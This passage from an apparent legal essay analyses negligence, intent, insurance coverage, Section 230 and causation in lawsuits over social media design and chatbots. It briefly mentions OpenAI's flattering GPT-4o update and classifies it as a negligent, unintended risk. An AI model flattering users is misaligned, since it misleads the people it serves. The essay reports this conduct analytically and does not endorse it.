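The largest company can be sure that it will hurt someone, even though it doesn't know whom. On a literal reading of the test, that company intends those injuries, while a start-up that ships the same feature with the same risk to each user does not.

A literal reading of the test would also condemn companies that did nothing wrong. In a comment on section 1, the Restatement gives the examples of a landowner who puts up a tall building, a railway company and a knife manufacturer. All three can confidently predict that people will get hurt, but the Restatement says that none of them causes the injuries intentionally. It would limit the test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area".

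Kenneth Simons (2012) defends a similar distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*. He argues that people who know they will hurt a particular person are ordinarily much more culpable than people who can only predict that a large activity will hurt somebody. If building one house is reasonable despite the risk to the workers, building a thousand at the same risk per house is not wicked merely because a serious injury is then almost certain.

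The drafters' limit to a small area is a little crude. Someone who poisons one bottle in a warehouse does not know who will drink it or where, but nobody would call the death unintended. The poisoner differs from the knife manufacturer mainly in having no good reason to impose the risk. Simons's argument is therefore more convincing than the drafters' limit, which is also hard to apply to a service that people use everywhere.

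A company that sells millions of knives can predict that some people will be cut without intending to injure them, unlike someone who pulls away a chair as another person sits down. A feed with millions of users is more like the knives, so a forecast of injuries does not by itself prove intent. But knives are useful, and their buyers can see the blade. A platform has no such defence if its night-time autoplay fails Judge Hand's test, which weighs the cost of precautions against the risk of harm. An accurate internal forecast of the injuries is then good evidence of recklessness.

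The limit may also protect technology companies less than it protects builders, because the companies keep records on each user. Suppose a platform tests a new notification on 1,000 teenagers, learns that it is making about 50 of them ill, and keeps sending it to the same 1,000. The platform cannot name the 50, but it knows they belong to this small group.

A user who tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself tonight is a particular victim, but perhaps only the software has processed his message. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but they have rarely had to decide whether an automated alert that no employee read counts as knowledge. If it doesn't, a company could stay ignorant by never sending alerts to a person, though a jury could still find that a reasonable company would have sent them.

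### Hartford v. Instagram

Meta has already lost its insurers' help with legal bills over the question of intent. Companies in the Hartford and Chubb groups sold liability insurance to Facebook, Instagram or Meta at various times between 2004 and 2023. When Meta later faced about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and suits by 43 states, it asked the insurers to pay for its defence. They mostly refused, but agreed to defend some individual claims while reserving the right to contest coverage.

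Hartford sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, in November 2024. Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled for the insurers on 27 February 2026 in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026).

He applied California law, which is normally generous to policyholders. An insurer has to pay for a defence if any conceivable theory could bring a single issue in the complaint within the policy. Meta's policies covered bodily injury from an "occurrence", which both sides took to mean an accident. Rennie asked two questions:

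1. Did the complaints allege anything other than strictly deliberate conduct?
2. If not, did they allege some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that may have produced the harm?

Meta answered yes to the first question because the plaintiffs had pleaded negligence and alleged that it "should have known" of the danger. Rennie considered the alleged conduct instead of those labels. He cited a California case about a woman who hired contractors to cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. Despite her mistake, the contractors cut the trees on purpose. An unintended act, such as dropping a chainsaw, would have been different. In a case about advertisements for gun accessories, the equivalent would have been a misprint.

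Meta could not point to a similar mistake. It presumably could have if an engineer had meant to switch autoplay off for children but shipped the wrong setting. But the plaintiffs alleged that Meta built its features to maximise engagement, and Rennie held that this purpose made the conduct deliberate even if Meta never meant to hurt anyone.

In a footnote, he acknowledged that California courts call a policyholder's subjective intent irrelevant yet examine the policyholder's purpose. He reconciled the two by treating purpose as an "undeniable, high-level motive", such as selling guns or cutting trees. Choosing a design and wanting engagement therefore satisfied the first part of the test.

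Meta also relied on allegations that it had carelessly failed to warn users. Rennie treated these as misrepresentation claims, which California courts do not regard as accidents, and as inseparable from the deliberate design. But he noted that a failure to warn might in principle be a separate basis for negligence, and that Meta had not argued the point separately. Another company could, since a forgotten warning looks much more like an accident than a feature that took months to build.

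On the second question, Meta said it had not anticipated that content on its platforms would lead to eating disorders or self-harm. Rennie replied that harm can be foreseeable without being intended, citing a man who deliberately kicked someone in the groin but did not mean to cause the resulting injury. He also cited a more useful case, in which damage to a floor was not an accident even though the builder had underestimated the moisture problem it knew about when it laid the carpet tiles.

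Meta also argued that third parties had created the harmful posts. In *Ledesma* (2018), an employer was accused of negligently hiring an employee who sexually assaulted a child, and the California Supreme Court treated the assault as an accident from the employer's point of view. Rennie found Meta's position closer to that of an opioid distributor, which could not escape by blaming doctors, pharmacists and users. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's content, so it could not claim to be surprised by harmful content.

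### The criticism and the appeal

Malone and O'Neill, lawyers at a firm that represents policyholders, object that the ruling could remove coverage for unintended results, which are "the core of insurance", whenever they follow from a deliberate business decision. In *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (2026), they add that if a product achieves its commercial goal, an insurer can describe almost any side effect as a foreseeable part of the plan.

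This objection is serious because designers choose the design of every product, and negligence itself requires foreseeable harm. If deliberate design plus foreseeable harm always ruled out an accident, insurance against negligent design would cover little beyond inadvertent mistakes. *Ledesma* suggests that California law does not go that far, since the employer in that case had hired its employee on purpose. Malone and O'Neill think courts may confine the ruling to products that encourage online engagement.

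Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) connects the ruling with the earlier decisions on opioids and gun accessories. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Tae Andrews, another lawyer for policyholders, called it "nothing new" but accused Delaware's courts of "hollowing out the duty-to-defend standard".

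Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. After the K.G.M. verdict, it argued that because a jury had found it negligent, a reasonable jury could see its conduct as accidental. He refused on 13 May, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). The insurers' duty to defend Meta depended on the allegations and on what the insurers knew when Meta asked for a defence, so evidence from the trial came too late. He added that under California law a company can be liable for negligence without having had an "accident" that its insurance covers. He took no position on whether the jurors thought Meta's conduct was accidental.

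He also had not decided what Meta intended. He had read the complaints without testing whether they were true, and Meta could still disprove them in the injury cases.

Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The court did not appear to have ruled by early December. Rennie's decision is only one court's view of California law, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*. A second view may come from Google's coverage dispute, which a California state court will hear instead of Rennie, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*.

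### Careless and malicious at once

The K.G.M. jurors found Meta negligent and also found "malice, oppression, or fraud". Both findings can stand because, in California law, negligence doesn't quite mean failing to notice a danger, and malice doesn't quite mean wanting to do harm.

A driver who races past a school at 100 miles an hour has failed to take reasonable care. If she knows that children are crossing, she is still negligent, but she has also consciously disregarded their safety. California's definition of malice covers despicable conduct that consciously disregards others' safety, as well as conduct meant to injure. A jury can therefore find that a decision was negligent and, on stronger evidence, that it was also malicious.

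| Decision | What the defendant must have known or meant | Result for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (K.G.M. jury) | Nothing, if a reasonably careful company would have known of the danger | Negligent |
| Malice, by conscious disregard (K.G.M. jury) | It knew of the danger and disregarded it | Malice, oppression or fraud |
| Accident (Delaware court) | It meant to do the act, and the harm was foreseeable | No accident alleged |

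None of the three results requires a finding that Meta wanted children to become ill. The verdict form did not separate malice from oppression or fraud, so the jurors may not all have had conscious disregard in mind. But Judge Kuhl pointed to evidence of conscious disregard when she upheld the verdict.

### Carelessness, recklessness, knowledge or structure?

Large companies rarely know something in the way a person does. One team writes a worried memo, another disputes its statistics, and the managers who approve a launch may have read neither. After a child has died, the memo looks like a clear warning, although it may have been one of hundreds. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can win by showing what a careful company would have learned, without proving what any particular employee believed. Negligence also fits OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company released after running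 the wrong tests and withdrew within days, and the hospital model that used spending to measure illness.

Negligence is too weak a description if a company gets a specific warning, has an inexpensive precaution available and launches anyway. Suppose the platform's own test shows that a night-time limit on autoplay would prevent injuries that far outweigh its cost. Managers who read that result and leave autoplay on are reckless, because they have knowingly accepted a serious risk without good justification. A plaintiff would have to show that the warning reached people with the power to act on it and that it concerned the kind of harm she suffered. A memo showing only that 11-year-olds often return to an app would not be enough.

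For knowing harm, the bar is higher still. A company would have to be practically certain of harm to an identifiable person or a small group, as with the 1,000 teenagers in the notification test. Chatbot plaintiffs have a better chance of proving this than feed plaintiffs, because a conversation can show both who is at risk and what the danger is. But most suicidal conversations do not end in death, so a company that reads one usually learns of a grave risk rather than a near certainty.

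Sometimes the problem is market-wide. If one platform stops its feed at midnight, teenagers may move to a rival, and advertisers will follow them. Judge Biedscheid considered this when he declined to restrict Meta's autoplay in New Mexico while its competitors kept theirs. Harm may also build up from many small effects, such as slight increases in political hostility, none of which would support a lawsuit on its own.

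Competition explains why a company took a risk but does not show that it had no choice. Judge Learned Hand held two tugs liable for lacking radios, although most of their competitors lacked them too. Structural explanations like competition are most useful for harms that would continue even if any one company behaved well, but they are a poor defence for a company whose own feature injured a particular child.

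A company can become negligent or reckless without changing its product. Leaving autoplay on may be reasonable while nobody has evidence of harm, negligent once a careful company would have looked for that evidence, and reckless once the company's managers have seen it.

### How risk taxonomies sort these cases

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides up AI risks differently from the courts. It sorts them partly by intent, counting a risk as intentional if the harm is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal and as unintentional if the harm is unexpected. A feed whose designers expected some teenagers to lose sleep would therefore be an intentional risk, though tort law would probably not call that intent. The repository also groups designers who carelessly failed to expect harm with those who could not have expected it. This is reasonable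 in a catalogue of published risks, but negligence depends on the difference between the two.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) divide large-scale risks into six types according to whose actions caused them, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. In "willful indifference", an AI system's creators allow widespread harm, such as mental illness, as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. This category closely matches the accusation against Meta, but it covers both recklessness and knowing harm, so a court would still have to ask how certain the harm was. Critch and Russell reserve "worse than expected" for systems that turn out harmful by mistake, and "diffusion of responsibility" for harms with no uniquely accountable creator.

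In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to dividing every risk into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system failed or a person misused it. They add a third category, structural risks, which arise from how technology and its surroundings, including competition, shape each other.

| Case | MIT repository | Critch and Russell | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
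|---|---|---|---|
| Feed launched despite internal warnings about children | Intentional, if the company expected the harm | Willful indifference | Partly structural, if competition drove the launch |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Unintentional | Worse than expected | Accident |
| Hospital model that predicted spending | Unintentional | Worse than expected | Accident, with a structural cause in unequal care |

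The entries are one plausible reading, and a few facts could change them. If OpenAI's managers had expected the flattery and launched for growth, the second row would look much like the first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories also overlap, so a court could still find that one company was careless even if the harm is described as structural.

### Judging conduct by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would make much of this search for a mental state unnecessary. A court can ask whether the people behind an AI program took reasonable care, or it can presume that they intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions.

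A reasonable-care standard applies even when nobody at the company read the alert. A jury does not have to decide whether the company "knew" what its software had flagged, because jurors can ask what a careful company would have done with such alerts.

The presumption of intent is riskier. Foreseeable harm is an ordinary part of negligence, so a court that presumed intent from it would treat most careless designers as intentional wrongdoers. The presumption may be sensible where a company could otherwise avoid liability by using a program in place of an employee, but it would be an unfair basis for punishment. A program's lack of intentions is also no reason to ignore those of its makers. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can testify about what he knew, and jurors may reasonably care about his answer.

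### What the label changes

Insurance cover depends only partly on whether the claim is labelled negligence. After Rennie's ruling, a company accused only of negligence may still have to pay for its own defence. Rennie did not decide whether insurers must pay damages, though an insurer with no duty to defend rarely has to pay a judgment. California's Insurance Code separately bars cover for a policyholder's wilful acts. Courts have applied that bar where the policyholder knew that damage was highly probable or substantially certain, but not where it was merely reckless.

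As Recamara notes in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (2026), alleging deliberate design helps plaintiffs avoid Section 230's protection for hosted content, but it also gives insurers a reason not to pay. Losing that coverage matters little when the defendant is Meta, which can afford its own lawyers and damages. It could matter a great deal to someone injured by a small chatbot company with few assets, because proving worse conduct might leave the victim with less money.

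To make a corporation pay punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must also prove that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malice, oppression or fraud, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A junior researcher's warning is therefore not enough unless someone senior ignored it. Companies cannot insure themselves against punitive damages, because the California Supreme Court has held that public policy forbids it.

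The precedent most relevant to statistical knowledge is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a boy who was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Crash tests had shown that the fuel system was weak, and Ford could have fixed it for a few dollars a car. Although Ford did not know who would be burned and did not want anyone to be, California's Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, holding that malice includes conscious disregard of probable injury. So even if a company avoids a finding of intent because it could not identify its victims in advance, it can still be punished for disregarding the danger to them.

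*Grimshaw* gives companies a reason not to study the harm their products might cause. The court condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits, although Hand's formula requires a similar comparison. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that mock jurors tended to punish car companies for having made such calculations. A platform's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to study teenagers' health at all. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a company that avoids the research is still liable for harms the research would have revealed. Courts could weaken the incentive further by punishing companies only for undercounting injuries or ignoring the result, and not for making the calculation.

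The label also determines what a plaintiff has to prove. Published studies and a competitor's safer design may be enough to show negligence, but proving conscious disregard usually requires internal messages, test results and testimony from executives, which can take years to obtain.

Finally, the answer affects blame, because a finding of negligence covers both a company that never looked for a danger and one that read the warnings and carried on. The K.G.M. jurors could distinguish the two because they had a separate form for conduct that warrants punitive damages. When Meta settles with a state or another teenager, no judge or jury makes a finding about what its managers knew.

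## Does protection for speech and hosted content defeat the claim?

Even a company that ignored internal warnings owes nothing if federal law bars the lawsuit. American platforms rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for content that other people supply, and on the First Amendment, which protects their own speech. Meta and YouTube raised both defences against the K.G.M. verdict and will raise them again on appeal.

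### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had excused CompuServe, which did not review what users posted. A service was therefore safer if it left everything up. Section 230 removed that incentive by barring courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

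Many courts decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by asking what the company would have to do to meet its alleged duty. The claim fails if the company would have to monitor or remove users' posts, but it has a much better chance if the company could leave every post alone.

Protection for hosted content can still apply to a claim framed as one about design. A plaintiff known as John Doe alleged that the dating app Grindr recommended him to adults for sex when he was 15, and that four of them raped him. He sued over a defective product, but a federal judge ruled that he was really suing over the publication of users' content, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, as SCOTUSblog reports. Grindr could not have prevented such matches without monitoring its users' profiles and messages.

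### From the Speed Filter to the feed

Snapchat's Speed Filter let users add their current speed to a photo or video. In 2017 three young people in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Parents sued, alleging that Snap knew many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the negligent design claim proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made it safer without altering anything its users posted.

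*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dare in a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression. That reasoning would leave very little of Section 230's protection, since almost every service has to put posts in some order.

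The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P.'s father was one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by showing him racist posts. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence and product liability claims because arranging posts is part of publishing them, even when the aim is engagement. Newspapers do something similar when they choose front-page stories to sell copies.

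*Patterson v. Meta* (2025) arose from a racist attack that killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and victims' relatives alleged that several platforms had addicted and radicalised the gunman. A New York appeal court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. The majority held that Section 230 barred the claims. It added that if the recommendations were instead the platforms' own speech, as in *Anderson*, the First Amendment would protect them, so the platforms would win either way.

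The Speed Filter would have been just as dangerous whatever the photo showed. In the other three cases, someone died because of the content of particular posts or videos. K.G.M.'s claim falls in between because other people's posts kept her scrolling, but she did not base her claim on any particular post.

### The rulings of 2026

Massachusetts's highest court considered a claim of this intermediate kind on 10 April 2026. The state alleges that Meta designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children. *Massachusetts High Court* (Volokh, 2026) reprints the main passages of the unanimous opinion. The court held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable both for disseminating information and for the content of that information. The claim over infinite scroll, autoplay and disappearing posts did not meet the second condition because it was "indifferent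 as to the content published".

The law professor Eric Goldman objects that choosing a story and choosing its place on the page are parts of one decision. In his blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), he predicts that plaintiffs will say they are suing over the design choices that promoted a post, not over the post itself. But the court's test handles this fairly well. If what the promoted post said hurt the plaintiff, the claim still depends on content and Section 230 still bars it, so M.P. would probably have lost in Massachusetts too.

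The ruling assumed that the state's allegations were true, and a trial without a jury is due in May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*. The ruling concerned consumer protection, not negligence. On 24 April, Nevada's Supreme Court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a case that does include negligence and design defect claims.

Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review both decisions. In its Nevada filing, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta counts eight federal appeal and state courts in favour of its reading of Section 230 and four against. The count comes from a party to the case, but the courts do disagree. By early December the Court did not appear to have acted on either petition.

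State and federal courts disagree even within California. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, considered each platform feature separately. She ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds, the lack of night-time limits and engagement algorithms, but not over weak parental controls or age checks. Jurors in K.G.M.'s state case could blame infinite scroll for her injuries, while a federal jury under that ruling could not treat it as a careless design.

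### Could anyone become addicted to drying paint?

In a June 2026 ruling, Judge Kuhl wrote that K.G.M. had presented a case that her harms from YouTube "flowed directly from" its "design architecture", not from content (quoted in MediaPost). Kuhl did not decide what had caused the harms, but she found substantial evidence that YouTube's features would maximise engagement to the point of addiction "regardless of the particular content" they carried. On this view, autoplay can harm a child whatever the next video is about.

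Mike Masnick replies with a thought experiment in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but with nothing to watch except paint drying. Nobody would be addicted, he argues, so the features matter only because of the content they deliver.

His premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a teenager loses this much sleep each night (the figures are invented):

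| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of drying paint | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Videos the teenager enjoys | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

A plaintiff would compare the two figures in the second row, where the videos are the same and autoplay reduces sleep by 40 minutes. Masnick is looking at the first row, where autoplay has no effect. A car with faulty brakes is also harmless without petrol, but we would still blame the brakes for a crash. The Massachusetts court made the same point when it said that a feature's need for some content "is not controlling".

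The thought experiment shows that Kuhl's "regardless" is too broad, because whether autoplay harms people depends on whether the videos are interesting. Her reasoning is defensible if "regardless" means that the harm did not depend on which of the many interesting videos K.G.M. saw.

Masnick's argument is stronger for some injuries than for others. If autoplay takes a girl from one extreme diet video to the next and she develops an eating disorder, much of the harm comes from what the videos show. The same objection applies to K.G.M.'s distress about her appearance, to the extent that it came from comparing herself with other people's pictures. The beauty filters are different because the platform supplied them, as Snap supplied the Speed Filter.

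### Autoplay, notifications and ranking

The changes a plaintiff might demand affect users' posts to very different degrees.

| Change | Must the company check what posts say? | Does it change which posts people are offered? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn autoplay off at night | No | No |
| Hold notifications until morning | No | No |
| Give comments less weight in ranking | No | Yes |
| Keep dangerous dares out of children's feeds | Yes | Yes |

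Autoplay is the plaintiffs' best example because turning it off leaves every video available and the viewer has to press a button to start the next one. Meta's petition compares autoplay and endless scroll to a television channel running a marathon of one show. The comparison supports Meta's view that deciding how much to show is part of publishing. But turning autoplay off does not limit how much anyone may watch, so it barely interferes with that decision.

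It can be unclear who wrote a notification. The Massachusetts court suggested in a footnote that Meta wrote its notifications, while Goldman asks where the information in them comes from. Meta writes a message such as "Ana commented on your photo", but the message reports a user's comment. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over the timing of notifications about users' content, and that the First Amendment barred claims over the timing of the platforms' own. That seems too generous to the platforms, because a notification at two in the morning can wake a child whoever wrote it, and the company can delay it without reading it.

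Ranking is the plaintiffs' weakest example. A platform can reduce the weight on comments without reading any posts, so the change appears to pass the test about monitoring and removal. But the change's only purpose is to put different posts at the top, which looks much more like an editor's choice. Even Nevada's court accepts that Section 230 bars claims that seek to "curtail or alter the mix of third-party content". Plaintiffs also usually object to ranking because it selects angrier or more extreme posts, so their complaint is partly about the content of those posts. K.G.M. won without the ranking theory, which Kuhl had excluded.

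A failure-to-warn claim could survive even if a design claim fails. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find rape victims but did not warn her. A warning would not have required the site to remove anything. That could help K.G.M. on appeal, because her jurors also found a negligent failure to warn.

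### When is a feature speech?

Plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by arguing that a feature is the company's own choice. Meta replies that its choices about how to present posts are editorial judgments, which the First Amendment protects. It relies on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

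A feature can be Meta's own conduct without being Meta's speech, so a court can consistently place it outside both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta argues otherwise in its petition. It says the Nevada court put the same decisions outside Section 230 because they are Meta's editorial choices and outside the First Amendment because they are "merely" that, and that "both cannot be right". But a bookshop that stays open until midnight is making its own decision, not its authors', and is not expressing an opinion. It is harder for a court that follows *Anderson* to reject both defences, because that court avoids Section 230 by treating the recommendation as the company's speech.

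*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's most important statement on feeds, concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards about content. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to such standards.

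Few commercial feeds fit that exception completely, although it resembles engagement ranking. Instagram and TikTok predict what users will watch, and also remove or demote posts that break their rules. A court would have to decide whether to judge the feed as a whole or to judge the rules and the predictions separately. Judging them separately seems better, because a platform expresses a view about racism when it bans racist abuse, but not about a video when it predicts that someone will watch it for 40 seconds.

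The Nevada court read more into *Moody* than the footnote contains. *Addiction Lawsuit Against TikTok Can Proceed in Nevada* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's 2025 TikTok decision as saying that the Supreme Court had declined to consider features that "shape an addictive user experience". The footnote does not mention addiction, and the Supreme Court did not decide the question in the plaintiffs' favour by leaving it open. Meta is right that American law has no established exception for addictive speech.

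Even if a platform's design counts as protected expression, the plaintiffs' claim may survive. At the hearing in Massachusetts, one of the justices remarked that the design "doesn't care" whether it is showing Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* "or nonsense", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Litigation Shield Under Fire in Massachusetts Court*. If so, a rule against the design could also apply regardless of content. Courts uphold such rules more readily than rules that target what people say. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park, although music is protected expression. Such a rule must serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A duty to switch off autoplay for children at night would have a good chance of meeting that standard.

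The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2025 when it reviewed California's law on addictive feeds. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds* reports that the court left most of the law in place, including limits on feeds for minors, but blocked a requirement to hide like and share counts by default because that rule depended on content. Judge Biedscheid's order that Meta hide "like" counts in New Mexico could face the same objection, though the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts there.

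### Would liability suppress lawful speech?

If a platform loses a lawsuit over videos that encouraged an eating disorder, its cheapest response may be to hide everything on the subject, including advice from doctors and groups for people in recovery, because its filters cannot reliably tell helpful posts from harmful ones. The platform can be held liable for a harmful post it leaves up, but loses almost nothing when it removes a helpful one. This is a strong reason to keep Section 230's protection against claims that depend on what users posted.

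The same worry is much weaker for autoplay, since a platform that fears another lawsuit over the feature can change it. But a jury may not separate the two kinds of claim, since testimony like K.G.M.'s mixes design with content. A cautious company might conclude that distressing posts make any trial harder to win, and remove them as well.

Masnick also worries about small sites, because even a forum that lists its newest posts first has made a design choice. Such a forum would probably win, as few jurors would call that order careless, but it might not be able to afford the trial. The Ninth Circuit increased that risk in August when it ruled that Meta could not yet appeal in the federal cases. According to the opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. A company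 that fails to get a case dismissed at the start must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal on that ground.

How carefully judges sort the claims at the start matters a great deal, because a volunteer-run forum, unlike Meta, cannot pay for years of litigation. A judge who makes each plaintiff name the feature, the injury and the change they want can dismiss a complaint about users' posts before the expensive stages. The judge cannot do that if the plaintiff alleges only that a site is "addictive".

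## Can an injury be traced to the design?

A plaintiff who has named a feature, an injury and a change still has to prove that the feature caused the injury. She must prove both general causation, meaning that the design can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it harmed her. An experiment with thousands of people can address only general causation. A girl's medical records may show when she became ill, but not whether infinite scroll can make people ill.

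Judge Kuhl relied on this distinction in September 2025, six months before the K.G.M. verdict, when the platforms tried to exclude the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation. Her ruling, Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), required the experts to show only that the platforms' design "is capable of causing" a type of harm, not that it was the only possible cause or had hurt a particular child. She allowed ten of them to testify but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

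Kuhl had to decide whether the experts' reasoning was sound enough for jurors to hear, a much lower standard than whether they were right. She followed *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. No study had directly linked the two, but California's Court of Appeal let his experts infer the link from other research. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the same court had upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single study of a diabetes drug, although the study itself warned that the result might be a false positive. The social media experts had far more research to draw on.

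Each side has complained about rulings on experts. In March 2026 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media doesn't harm children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Defence lawyers argue in Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) that some courts let jurors decide whether an expert is reliable when the judge should decide.

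### But-for cause and substantial factor

A but-for cause is one without which the injury would not have happened. California's substantial-factor test usually includes that requirement and also excludes trivial contributions. The two tests give different results when each of two causes was enough by itself. Suppose abuse at home and use of an app would each have made a girl depressed without the other. Neither is a but-for cause, so under a strict but-for test, neither the abuser nor the app's company would be liable. Under California law, jurors can treat each cause as a substantial factor.

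More often, an app makes an existing problem worse. The company is then liable for the added harm, even if a healthier teenager would have been fine.

Tracing an injury to the design is harder because the jury has to leave harm from users' posts out of the damages. Kuhl conceded that separating it "may not be an easy task", but compared it to estimating how much of a wrongly dismissed employee's depression came from losing the job when the employee is also going through a divorce. Her comparison is fair, though a dismissal and a divorce are separate events, unlike a video and the autoplay that delivered it.

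### How a small average can hide grave harm

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Suppose an app worsens its users' mood by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. Every user could feel 0.04 standard deviations worse, which nobody would notice. The average would be the same if 2% of users felt 2 standard deviations worse, enough to take a person from the middle of the range to about the bottom fortieth, and the other 98% felt no different.

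Courts dealing with illness often use a risk ratio, which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. If the ratio is R, the share of exposed people's cases that the exposure caused is

(R − 1) / R

If a harm is twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, a ratio of 2, half the cases in the exposed group would have happened anyway. Above 2, the exposure caused more than half of those cases, so it more likely than not caused any one of them, which is the standard a civil plaintiff has to meet to prove causation.

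Here is an invented feature used by 10,000 teenagers, 500 of whom are unusually vulnerable to it.

| | Cases of depression without the feature | Cases with it | Risk ratio | Share of cases the feature caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 other teenagers | 190 | 190 | 1 | 0% |
| 500 vulnerable teenagers | 10 | 60 | 6 | 83% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 20% |

A study of all 10,000 teenagers would find a ratio of 1.25, and a plaintiff who relied on it alone would lose. But if she can show that she belongs to the vulnerable group, the odds are five to one in her favour. A company could therefore accurately report that its feature barely affects the average teenager, even if the feature had made 50 teenagers ill.

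The formula works only if the ratio reflects a real effect of the feature, not a difference between people who use it and people who don't, and if the plaintiff is typical of the group studied. The feature also has to add cases instead of bringing them forward. If it makes people ill at 15 who would otherwise have become ill at 19, the number of cases by age 20 doesn't change, even though each of them lost four healthy years.

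In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit applied California law and required statistics showing that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. It accepted that a smaller increase might be enough alongside other evidence about the plaintiff. The court in *Garner* was more permissive. The expert estimated that exposure like the railway worker's caused three or four extra cancers per thousand people, far too few to double the ordinary lifetime risk. The court still let him testify that diesel had probably caused the lymphoma.

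### What happens when people leave social media

Before the 2020 US election, academics and Meta together ran the largest experiment on leaving social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of each sample to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for only the first week. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

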